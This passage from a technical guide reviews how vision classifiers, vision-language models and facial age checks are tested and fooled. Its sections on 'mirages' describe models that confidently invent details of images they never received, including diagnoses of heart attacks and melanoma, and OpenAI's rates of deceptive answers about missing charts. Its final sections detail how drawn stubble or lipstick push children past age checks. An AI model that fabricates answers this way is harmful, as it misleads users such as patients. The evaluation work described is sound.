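| CPPN patterns, 2,000 queries per class | 90.81%, then 83.97% | 51.62%, then 60.05% | 79.48%, then 75.42% |
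| Direct encoding, 50,000 queries | 99.91%, then 99.72% | 79.51%, then 2.60% | 99.49%, then 99.95% |
| SPOOF, 50,000 queries before and 150,000 after | 96.85%, then 97.24% | 98.02%, then 99.72% | 99.61%, then 99.99% |

Only one of the nine combinations improved much: on ResNet-50, static from direct encoding fell to a median of 2.60%. A tester who had run only that search would have declared the network repaired, but SPOOF still reached 99.72% on the retrained ResNet-50. Even with direct encoding, the improvement was incomplete. The mean was 16.06%, and the search still succeeded for 35.4% of the classes by Gupta and colleagues' loose measure.

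SPOOF had three times as many queries against the retrained networks, so its two figures don't fairly compare difficulty. Gupta and colleagues report that retraining delayed the search, which could help against an attacker who pays for each query. But retraining didn't stop a search that took under five hours for all 1,000 classes on the slowest of the three networks.

They conclude that retraining offers no meaningful protection, but they retrained only the last layer. This left the features unchanged, so the last layer could only weigh them differently. If a patch of dots produces nearly the same features as a safety pin, no set of weights will separate them. The experiment is therefore good evidence against retraining the last layer alone, but weak evidence about training a whole network.

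The AlexNet results suggest the difference is large. In 2014, training the whole network lowered the figure for CPPN images from 88.1% to 11.7%. In 2025, training the last layer lowered it from 90.81% to 83.97%, with a similar number of fooling images and the same search budget. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams used different software and sampled their fooling images differently, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points between the final figures.

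### Training for low confidence on outliers and noise

Instead of adding a class, a developer can train the network to be unsure about unfamiliar images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced this method, called outlier exposure, in a paper published in 2019. Each training step uses labelled photographs and unlabelled outliers, and the penalty has two parts:

penalty = −log(probability of the right label) + α × [−average over all K labels of log(probability of that label)]

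The first part is the usual penalty, averaged over the labelled photographs. The second is an average over the outliers and is smallest when the network gives every label the same probability. With ten labels, an outlier that gets 99% for one label and equal shares for the rest adds 6.12 before it is multiplied by α, compared with 2.30 for an outlier that gets 10% for each label. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5.

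OpenOOD v1.5 has results for three classifiers. The baseline is softmax confidence after ordinary training. The outliers came from categories that are not in the test sets.

| Classifier | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% to 94.82% | 90.73% to 96.00% | 95.06% to 94.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% to 88.30% | 77.76% to 81.41% | 77.25% to 76.84% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% to 84.84% | 90.13% to 89.02% | 86.37% to 85.82% |

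The gain is large on small photographs and nearly disappears on ImageNet-200, which has 200 of ImageNet's categories. Zhang and colleagues didn't try the method on all 1,000 categories because they could hardly find outliers that didn't overlap with the test sets. The method is harder to use on classifiers that cover more categories, because fewer images are left to serve as outliers.

The accuracy column shows losses of about half a percentage point, but Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% on less ordinary pictures. They used the same kind of CIFAR-10 network and the same outliers, but tested on pictures of the ten listed objects from other collections, and on test photographs with blur, fog, noise and other damage. Training a network to be unsure about everything unusual makes it less reliable on unusual pictures of familiar things, and a test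 on ordinary photographs won't detect this.

The choice of outliers also limits which inputs the method can detect. Li and colleagues used photographs as outliers, and training on them didn't improve the detection of handwritten digits. They found the same limitation when they added an extra class for "unseen" inputs. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unseen" examples, correctly rejected bottles and cans but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

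For static, noise is the natural choice of outliers. Hein and colleagues used it in the paper that proved the theorem on growing scores. In their stronger version, each training step searches the neighbourhood of a noise image for the point the network labels most confidently, then penalises the confidence there. This covers a small region around each noise image instead of a single point. The search adds computation to every training step, and the result applies to the kinds of noise used in training. The theorem still holds for the retrained network.

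Some methods, such as LogitNorm, need no outliers. LogitNorm scales the logits to a fixed length during training, so the network can't reduce its loss just by making them larger. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the far AUROC from 85.23% to 91.54% and left accuracy about the same (76.45% compared with 76.18%), but lowered the near AUROC from 76.02% to 74.62%. It's a reasonable choice when the diagnosed problem is unusually long activations.

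### Certified bounds

A search can find a failure but can't prove that none exists. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that the classifier's confidence stays below some limit for every image in a stated region, such as all images whose colour values each differ by at most 0.01 from those of a given noise image.

The usual calculation tracks the lowest and highest values each number in the network can take. Suppose a classifier has two labels and two pixels, a and b, and the first label's score exceeds the second's by a lead of 3a − 2b. At a = b = 0.5, the lead is 0.5, which gives a confidence of 62.2% in the first label. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the lead can grow by at most 0.3 + 0.2, to 1.0, so that confidence can't exceed 73.1% anywhere in that region.

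With several layers, the program calculates each layer's limits from those of the layer before, and the limits become too wide. For example, if two activations both equal the same pixel value, their difference is always zero. But if the program uses only the fact that each lies between 0 and 1, it has to allow for any difference from −1 to 1. After many layers the bound may be 100%, which rules nothing out. Developers can train a network to keep its bounds narrow, but this restricts what the network can learn and tends to lower its accuracy on real photographs.

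The regions are also small compared with the changes a search can make. One SPOOF dot can change a colour value from 0 to nearly 1, so a bound for changes of up to 0.01 from a black canvas doesn't cover a black canvas with a single bright dot.

A tester should also check what a defense certifies. Randomized smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, can certify that small changes won't alter the label. This is useful against adversarial examples, but a fooling image can have a stable label too. Borji's search succeeded nearly every time against a smoothed network, with a brief dip at small changes. Smoothing also severely reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs because the network hadn't been trained for it.

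### How to test a repair

After every repair, the tester should report accuracy on real images and run a new search against the complete repaired system. The search should have at least the original budget and include a method that was not used in the repair. Repeated repairs each require a new search because the digit networks became harder to fool and then easier again with no change in method.

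An evaluation should report accuracy separately for three kinds of image. The first is ordinary photographs, and the test should use thousands of them, because a loss of half a percentage point is only five images in 1,000. The second is photographs of listed objects altered by blur, poor light or a different style, which is where outlier exposure lowered accuracy. The third is recognisable artificial pictures, such as drawings, if the classifier is supposed to label them.

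When a detector screens a classifier's inputs, the figure to report is the number of real images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the detector rejects 50, including 30 that the classifier labels correctly. The system now gives 870 correct answers. The classifier's own accuracy is still 90%, so reporting only that would leave out the 30 correct answers lost to the detector.

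## Testing models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model that answers in words, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, takes an image and a typed question from the user. Its reply may be an answer, a hedged answer, a request for another picture or a refusal. It can reject an image without a separate detector, for example by replying that the picture is blank, whereas a classifier with a fixed list of labels needs a detector in front of it to do so.

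Free-text answers are harder to score because there is no list of labels to check them against, and the model doesn't return one confidence figure for the whole answer. Its confidence shows in the wording. "The plate is BYR 3342" is more confident than "The plate might start with B". Someone has to read each answer and decide whether it counts as declining to answer.

A fixed-label classifier can't run without an image, but a vision-language model also has the question to work from, so it can answer "Is there a fracture in this X-ray?" when no X-ray is attached. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named this failure a mirage, meaning an answer that describes an image the model didn't receive, without any sign of doubt. Later work also applies the term to answers that treat a blank or wrong image as the one the question asks about. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal a mirage, because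 the most common answer to a question is often correct.

### One question with five inputs

The basic test asks the same question five times and changes only the image. For the question "What colour is the cat's collar?", the inputs could be these:

| Input | Good response | Everyday equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A cat with a red collar | "Red" | Normal use |
| An all-black image | The image is blank | A failed camera |
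| A cat without a collar | This cat has no collar | A mix-up between similar files |
| A bridge | The image shows no cat | The wrong file |
| No image | No image is attached | A failed upload |

Asadi and colleagues removed the image altogether. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, used the other four inputs. Two rates summarise the results:

mirage rate = answers that treat a missing, blank or wrong image as the right one / all answers to such inputs

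false abstention = right images for which the model declines / all right images

Tests that substitute a wrong image of the same kind need the most care. If the question is about the color of a cat's collar and the substitute photo shows a different cat in a blue collar, "blue" is a good answer, and the model has no way to detect that the user meant another cat. Similarly, "Is the heart enlarged?" has an answer for any chest X-ray, including one from the wrong patient. The tester needs to ask about something the substitute image doesn't show. Detecting a mix-up between two patients requires checking the file's identity, because the error isn't visible in the image.

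### Judging whether an answer declines

When there are thousands of answers to check, testers usually have another language model read them. Asadi and colleagues gave each answer to GPT-5 and asked whether the answer mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate was the share of answers in which GPT-5 found neither.

This rule can misclassify answers in both directions. "This may be a hairline fracture" doesn't count as a mirage because it expresses uncertainty, even though no X-ray exists. "Please see a doctor about this" probably does count, because it expresses no doubt and doesn't mention that the image is missing.

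The rule works even less well with wrong images. If the model receives the bridge image and answers "The photo shows a bridge over a river", the answer is accurate, but a judge that reads only the text will classify it as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also gave their main judge, GPT-5.5, the question and a caption of the image the model had received. An answer to a blank or wrong image counted as a mirage unless it pointed out the problem or, for an unrelated image, described what the image showed. When they gave the judge the images instead of captions, 97.9% of its verdicts stayed the same.

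They then compared both kinds of judge with human labels. Two annotators labelled 420 answers without knowing which version of the model had written them, and a third person settled disagreements. The judge with captions flagged 95.7% of the mirages that people identified, but people agreed with only 60.4% of its flags. For the judge that read only the answer, the figures were 96.1% and 48.3%.

Each judge inflates the mirage rate by a factor equal to the first figure divided by the second, which is about 1.6 for the judge with captions and 2.0 for the other. The five versions that people checked kept the same ranking, but the factor could differ between models. A tester comparing models should therefore have people label a random sample of answers from each.

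### Answers with no image attached

Asadi and colleagues made Phantom-0, a test set of 200 questions that refer to images but come without any. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs, licence plates, handwriting, birds, circuit diagrams, crowds and paintings.

The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described non-existent images more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues then added an instruction of a kind evaluators commonly use, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." This raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Each category had only ten questions, so differences between categories mean little unless they are very large.

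The answers were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a microscope slide as kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, and both gave anatomical details that fit their answers.

In another experiment, Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times to describe and diagnose each of five kinds of medical image, again with no image attached. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses, but diseases were more common in total, including some that would call for urgent treatment, such as heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt stated that an image was attached, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would invent a diagnosis without that false statement.

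### How much of a benchmark score needs the images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images or video frames. They report the share of accuracy that survives:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on medical questions.

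These percentages include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its score. Random guessing among five options gets 20%. If we subtract that from both figures, the model kept 57%. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, because a model that gets 75% right with images would keep two thirds of its score by guessing at random.

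Asadi and colleagues also claim that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, where accuracy rose 36.7 points, from 32.1% without images to 68.8% with them. Even so, 44% accuracy without images is far above chance, and a benchmark that allows this is a poor measure of vision.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, with three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On test questions that weren't in its training data, the model beat every frontier model in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Its training on the benchmark's style of question gave it an advantage over the radiologists. The result shows that many of the answers can be inferred from the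 wording of the questions, but it isn't evidence that the model could diagnose anyone.

The proposed remedy, B-Clean, discards every question that any of the models under comparison answered correctly without its image. On MicroVQA this removed 77.0% of the questions. Some of those removals are due to chance, since three models guessing independently among five options would remove about 49% of the questions even from a benchmark whose questions all required the image. Every model got the remaining questions wrong when given only the text, so a model that relies on the text is bound to do badly on them. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell to 15.4%, no better than guessing. As with ImageNet-D, a test set selected for models' failures can't be used to estimate a typical error rate. B-Clean is more useful for comparing the models used in the selection, and their ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

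### Whether the question invites the answer

The question "What is the licence plate number?" implies that there is a picture. One could therefore object that a model that answers without one is only following the user's lead, as a student might attempt an exam question whose diagram failed to print.

Several results support part of this objection. Asadi and colleagues found that adding the false statement "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt greatly raised mirage rates. The companies' consumer apps normally noticed missing images more often than the same models did through their programming interfaces, but the added statement removed most of that advantage. The benchmark prompts for multiple-choice questions also told models that they must select exactly one answer, which gave them no option to decline. Because mirage rates depend heavily on wording, they are hard to interpret without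 the prompts used.

The behaviour can still do harm despite this objection. Someone whose upload has failed will ask the question in the same way, and a confident answer gives them no sign that the image is missing.

When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried, and in 23 of the 30 subjects on one of them. Guessing from the text doesn't fully explain this drop, because if the model had been doing that all along, the new instruction should have made little difference. They suggest that the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were present. That is possible, but the comparison covers only one model, and the new instruction also asked for a reason, which alone could have changed the answers.

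Tests with blank or wrong images answer the objection better, because an image is attached and the model has what it needs to notice the problem. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, still produced mirages for 73.9% of blank images. A tester can also measure the effect of the wording directly by adding a neutral version of the question ("If an image is attached, what is the plate number?") and one with a true statement that there are no attachments.

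### OpenAI's test with missing charts

CharXiv is a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI removed all the charts and measured how often the models' responses were deceptive. The rate was 87% for o3, its earlier reasoning model, and 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on. OpenAI's launch announcement described the same result as confident answers about images that didn't exist.

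The improvement may come from GPT-5's training, in which OpenAI removed important content, including images, from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The CharXiv test closely resembles that training, so the rate may be higher than 9% for other kinds of question. Asadi and colleagues found a much higher average rate on Phantom-0 across a group of models that included GPT-5, although the questions, settings and scoring all differed.

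The rate did not stay low. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports the rate for two later models, with and without strict rules about the answer's format, such as "Only output an integer".

| Model | Strict format | Lenient format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's high rate partly to the model obeying the required format when that conflicted with declining to answer. This accounts for the drop of about 35 points when the rules are lenient. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 was still 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. Strictness made no difference to GPT-5.1. The 9% in August may not be fully comparable, because the December card describes the measure as whether the model attempts an answer.

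A tester should try both conversational and fixed answer formats. Many programs that call these models require a bare number or a single letter, and a model that properly declines to answer in conversation may not decline under that requirement. The fixed format can include an option for declining, such as "Output an integer, or NONE if the chart is missing".

The text of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) discusses deception on prompts that resemble ordinary use but gives no number for missing charts.

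### Why ordinary training allows mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training penalty, the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images completely. The difference between their average penalties is

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer remains once we know what stands after the bar. Information theorists call this difference conditional mutual information. It measures how much the image adds to what the question already gives away.

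Suppose 99% of the questions "Is there a fracture?" in a training set have the answer "no", and the X-ray always settles the matter. A model that reads the X-rays perfectly has a penalty of zero. A model that ignores them and always gives "no" a probability of 99% has an average penalty of

0.99 × (−log 0.99) + 0.01 × (−log 0.01) = 0.056

If "yes" and "no" were equally common, a model that ignored the X-rays would have a loss of 0.693, about 12 times as high. Training therefore does little to make a model use the image when the answers are predictable.

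How often this applies depends on the subject. Across the ten domains in Ahmed and colleagues' data, images raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points. Where the gain is large, ordinary training does penalise a model that ignores the image.

Ahmed and colleagues also argue more generally that ordinary training examples always include the right image, so the penalty doesn't depend on what the model would do with a blank or wrong one. A model could read every training image perfectly and still answer confidently about a black square. They suppose that the model then answers as if it had seen the image that would usually accompany the question. This fits the invented diagnoses, because published medical images tend to show something wrong. However, Ahmed and colleagues don't demonstrate that the model works this way.

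### Training a model to decline

One proposed remedy, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), has two stages. In the first, the model learns to match each question with its own image instead of four others. In the second, it trains on each question paired separately with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. It must answer when given the right image and decline when given any of the others.

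Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models, some several times from different random starting points (seeds), for a total of 15 trained versions. They tested each version on 1,000 new questions with all four images. The mirage rate fell for all 15, from a range of 45.0–88.2% before training to 2.9–18.1% afterwards. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four seeds.

| Image | Measure | Before | After |
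|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images of the same kind as the correct one remained the hardest to reject, as they did for all 15 versions. A model can reject a black square or a bridge without reading the question closely, but to reject a second X-ray it has to compare the details of the question with the picture. The two annotators also found these images harder to judge, disagreeing on 46 of 140 answers about them, compared with 13 of 140 about blank images. In a separate check of 3,000 training pairs, Ahmed and colleagues found only two wrong images that plausibly did show what the question asked about, but the annotators' disagreements suggest that borderline cases are more common.

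However, the models also declined more of the right images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, false abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% over the four seeds, and was highest for the seeds with the fewest mirages. The lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, came from a version of InternVL3-8B that declined 44.3% of the right images. That version is hardly a success despite its low mirage rate, so mirage rates need to be read together with false abstention rates.

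Developers can shift this balance after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. For one seed on a smaller development set, this reduced false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, but the mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. Researchers should therefore compare remedies at the same rate of false abstention.

A further experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows which training examples matter. It used only the second stage, with different selections of examples.

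| Training examples | Mirage rate | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Right images and blanks | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Right, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 6.1% | 22.2% |

Further training on right images alone made the model answer almost everything, which fits the argument that the usual penalty doesn't cover other inputs. Adding blank images to the training eliminated mirages on blank images, but the model still produced mirages for 91.6% of wrong images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about right images didn't help either. The model had to be trained to decline on the kinds of image that should make it decline.

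The evidence for the first stage is much weaker. Ahmed and colleagues prove that one matching penalty would rule out a model that ignores images. With five candidate images, such a model scores them all equally and can't reduce the penalty below log 5, or 1.61. But when they trained with that penalty, mirages stayed near the original level. TIDE's version uses a different score, which the proof doesn't cover. Used alone, that version raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%, and they report that running it before the second stage didn't change the result.

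A detector can do nearly as well as training on some models. Ahmed and colleagues put a detector built on SigLIP in front of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This system had a mirage rate of 6.0% and a false abstention rate of 25.8%, compared with 6.0% and 29.2% for one trained version of the model. It answered 38.4% of questions about the right images correctly, while the trained version answered 45.4%. The original model alone answered 55.2% correctly, so both remedies lost many correct answers. Telling the original model to abstain when necessary gave a mirage rate of 7.0% but a false abstention rate of 38.0%.

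The training carried over to MMStar, a benchmark the team hadn't trained on, where mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy hardly changed. It made no clear difference on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model's answers change correctly when the image changes, so learning to decline apparently doesn't make a model better at reading images.

These mirage rates and OpenAI's results with missing charts all come from models released before mid-2026. Ahmed and colleagues published in October 2026, but the models they trained date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.2's result shows that a newer model can be worse than its predecessor, so each new model needs its own test.

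### When the image is present but may not matter

A model could also answer without using an image it did receive, which is harder to detect because the answer looks the same either way. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

They asked each question with and without its image. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labelled the answer with the image "mirage-like". If the model declined to answer without the image, they labelled the answer with the image "non-mirage-like". They also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times, and looked for cases where one phrasing led to a mirage-like answer and another didn't. This gave them pairs of answers about the same image and nearly the same question.

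A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations. Linear probes trained on these pairs reached up to 75% accuracy on Ovis and 81% on Qwen, where chance is 50% because each category has half the examples. The best results came from questions about radiology images. A classifier that used only the words of the answers did worse, so the probes were detecting more than vocabulary.

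Other probes used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and some exceeded 95%. The labels also come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, so these probes may score well partly because they recover the labelling rule.

The labels are only a proxy, as Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge. A model may interpret an X-ray correctly and reach the same answer it would have guessed without it, so matching answers don't prove that the model didn't use the X-ray.

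One proposal is that mirages have two causes. With textual biases, the model gets the answer from the question without using visual information. With spurious images, it forms internal features like those of a picture and answers from them. If so, removing giveaway wording from benchmarks would help only with textual biases.

The evidence for this division is indirect. The probes worked best on the radiology benchmark, where 98% of mirage-like answers and 99% of the others were to questions that seemed to need an image. The 98% figure therefore reflects the benchmark's questions more than the cause of its mirages. On the other two benchmarks, training separate probes for questions that did and didn't seem to need an image did not improve the results. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis, and testing it would require changing the internal features and observing whether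 the answers change.

### Edited images that contradict common knowledge

Edited images allow a more direct test of whether a model uses the picture. If the picture shows a dog with five legs, the question "How many legs does this animal have?" has a clear answer, five, which differs from the usual four. Declining to answer would be a mistake, because the image shows the answer.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals and checked the results by eye. They also changed logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and made grids in which one cell broke the pattern. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

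| Edited image | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Logos | 6.13% |
| Flags | 9.25% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% |
| Chess positions | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions, original and edited | 50.87% |

The average accuracy is 17.05% overall and about 11% without the optical illusions, which have yes-or-no answers, so guessing gets 50% of them right. Of all the answers, 75.70% matched what is usually true, such as a dog having four legs. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did similarly badly.

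The models answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. As Vo and colleagues argue, this shows that the models recognised the subjects. It isn't evidence that they can count, because a model that always answers "four" when asked how many legs a dog has would also get 100%.

Two further results suggest that familiarity is a large part of the problem. When Vo and colleagues removed or replaced the backgrounds, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of answers that matched common knowledge fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. A familiar setting evidently helps trigger the familiar answer, much as bamboo in an image can be enough for a classifier to label it "panda". Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the features from the models' image encoders, and it distinguished the leg counts with 95.26% accuracy, so the information about the extra leg was available,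 but the models' answers didn't reflect it.

Poor counting also contributes. Nobody has prior knowledge of the patterned grids, yet accuracy on them was only 22.44%. In many but not all of the wrong answers, the model gave the number that the surrounding cells would suggest. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark, so some pictures are hard for people too.

A tester can separate the two causes by adding pictures of an invented creature with five legs, drawn in the same style and at the same size as the dog. If the model counts the creature's legs correctly but not the dog's, its knowledge of dogs probably caused the error. If it miscounts both, the errors mainly reflect a weakness in counting.

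## Testing age checks and image moderation

A facial age check estimates a person's age from a photograph or short video, compares the estimate with a threshold, and returns a yes or a no. With a threshold of 13, an estimate of 13.4 passes and one of 12.9 fails. An image moderation classifier similarly decides whether a picture is safe to show. In both cases, the most worrying error is a wrong acceptance, which lets a child into a service for adults or lets a violent picture reach its audience.

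Some services leave a margin for error by setting the threshold well above the legal age. This higher threshold is called a challenge age, a term from British shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove they are 18. If a model estimates a 16-year-old's age as 20, the child passes a threshold of 18 but not one of 25. The higher threshold also means that many adults under 25 have to go through a second check.

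### Two errors to keep apart

An online check also needs liveness detection, software that determines whether the camera is facing a live person or a photograph of one. Either liveness detection or the age estimate can be wrong while the other is right, so a tester should record both results for every attempt.

| In front of the camera | Correct liveness result | Correct age result |
|---|---|---|
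| A 12-year-old | Live | Under 13 |
| A 12-year-old with drawn stubble | Live | Under 13 |
| A printed photograph of an adult | Not live | Adult |
| A video-game character on a screen | Not live | None, because it has no age |

The age model is wrong if the child with stubble passes, but if the printed photograph passes, the failure is in liveness detection. Retraining the age model won't fix that failure because "adult" is the right estimate for the picture.

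A liveness detector that looks only for prints, screens and masks should accept a child with a drawn moustache, because the child is a live person. AVPA, the trade body for age-check companies, confuses detecting a live person with detecting a disguise when its *Response to Internet Matters report* argues that a drawn moustache should not defeat credible liveness detection. A developer can also train a detector to recognise face paint, but a tester shouldn't assume that a system with liveness detection can do this.

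### Drawn stubble and lipstick

*Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested seven age models in isolation: three that predict age from faces, two image-text models fine-tuned to predict age groups, and two vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6) that had to answer with a single number. The photographs came from the public collections UTKFace, Adience and FairFace.

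For each photograph of a child, a program located the facial features and drew beard stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick on them. The original and altered pictures differed only in the drawing. The threshold was 13, and the main measure was

flip rate = children judged under 13 before the change but not after it / children judged under 13 before the change

| Change | Average flip rate | Highest for any model and collection | Average change in estimated age |
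|---|---|---|---|
| Beard stubble | 20.8% | 61.4% | +2.9 years |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 39.5% | +1.6 years |
| Eye makeup | 4.8% | 22.4% | −0.2 years |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 8.4% | +0.1 years |

The 61.4% comes from MiVOLO, which had the highest flip rate for stubble on all three collections. Without MiVOLO, the average for stubble would be about 15%. The model normally uses the body as well as the face, but these collections contain only faces, so it may have been at a disadvantage.

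LLaVA-1.6 was the most resistant model, with flip rates for stubble between 0.2% and 7.3%. It also had the lowest average error on unaltered photographs, 3.2 years. Accuracy alone doesn't explain its resistance, because ViT-Age had an average error of 3.3 years and stubble flipped between 10.1% and 37.3% of its correct decisions.

The flip rate leaves out children whom a model accepts without a disguise. On average, the models judged 12.1% of the children to be 13 or over from the original photographs, and 28.8% from the photographs with stubble. A service needs the second figure because it includes every child the models accept.

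The flip rate also leaves out changes in the other direction. On UTKFace, drawing a moustache on the children's faces raised the share that MiVOLO correctly recognised as children from 80.4% to 86.7%. A report should give the flip rate and the total share accepted before and after the change.

The children from FairFace were 3 to 9 years old and those from UTKFace were 6 to 12, so the FairFace results don't cover children just below the threshold, who need only a small shift to pass. One Adience age group runs from 8 to 13, so some of its "under-age" children may have been 13 and entitled to pass. Where a collection records exact ages, results for each year of age would be more informative.

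Flip rates also differed between groups of children. Averaged over the seven models on FairFace, stubble flipped 24.0% of correct decisions for Indian children and 23.7% for Black children, compared with 17.7% for white children and 13.9% for East Asian children. Lipstick flipped 10.2% of correct decisions for girls and 7.8% for boys. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that all four changes affect girls more, but the moustache rates were 2.0% for girls and 1.9% for boys. They give no margins of error for the groups.

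These differences may arise because the drawing adds more years for some groups, or because the model already overestimates those children's ages, so that a small addition pushes the estimate past 13. The average change in estimated age for each group would help distinguish between these causes.

### What a small retrained classifier recovered

Sarridis and colleagues also tried a fix that leaves the age models unchanged. They trained a small two-layer classifier on each model's internal features, using FairFace photographs, some of them altered. They measured how many children it classified correctly under whichever of the four changes gave the worst result.

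The original MiVOLO model classified only 29.8% of the FairFace children with stubble correctly. When altered photographs made up 1% of the under-age training examples, the small classifier classified 59.2% correctly with ordinary training and 93.0% with a method called BPA. BPA groups images with similar features and adjusts how much each group counts. Across all seven models, it reached between 89.2% and 95.6%. MiVOLO's features therefore still contained the information needed to identify children with stubble as children, although its own age estimates didn't reflect it.

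The evidence for the repair is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The test used the same four drawings as the training, so it doesn't show how the classifier handles other drawings. The results also cover only children, and a classifier that classified everybody as under 13 would score 100%. Without figures for teenagers and adults, we can't tell how many legitimate users the repaired system would turn away.

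LLaVA-1.6 did not improve by this measure. It classified 97.5% of the images of children with stubble correctly before the repair, and its worst result afterwards was 95.4%.

### Whether drawings on a photograph predict real faces

Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge that they drew the changes onto images instead of photographing people wearing makeup, and they call for tests with real, physically altered faces. Their comparison with an image generator suggests that the results depend heavily on how the changes are drawn. When Stable Diffusion 2 added them more realistically, the average flip rate rose from 20.8% to 36.3% for beards and from 2.5% to 15.7% for moustaches, but fell slightly for lipstick, from 9.9% to 8.8%.

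Realism may explain the increases, but a generator can also alter the skin or mouth while it adds the hair. Having the generator redraw the same area without adding hair would be a useful control. Since the two simulated moustaches gave such different results, neither is a reliable estimate of the effect of a pencilled one.

The best-known physical case comes from the UK, where the Online Safety Act requires some services to check ages. Internet Matters, a children's safety charity, surveyed families and held focus groups for *The Online Safety Act* (2026). A mother reported that a check verified her 12-year-old son as 15 after he drew a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil.

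This shows that a child with a drawn moustache can pass an age check, but not that the moustache was the reason. A 12-year-old boy in the same research reported that Roblox had estimated his age as 15, and he didn't mention a disguise. To test whether the moustache mattered, the same child would have to try the same service again with a bare face.

A proper physical test would include photographs of each volunteer with a bare face, with the change, and with a similar amount of pencil where it doesn't resemble hair. Each condition would need several photographs, because estimates can vary with light and angle. A first round could use volunteers aged 18 to 24 and a threshold of 25 to measure how often the change pushes an estimate past the threshold. The effect may differ on children's faces, so a system for children eventually needs a test with children, with their parents' consent.

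Even a physical test of the age model wouldn't show whether a child gets past the whole system. Services may also use account activity, identity documents or a second check, and Sarridis and colleagues leave open whether these would catch the model's errors. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) describes what services in the UK actually do. Most of those that the regulator studied had taken steps against circumvention, including liveness detection, but some had left out liveness detection or a challenge age. (Ofcom looked at checks for being over 18, while Sarridis and colleagues used a threshold of 13.)

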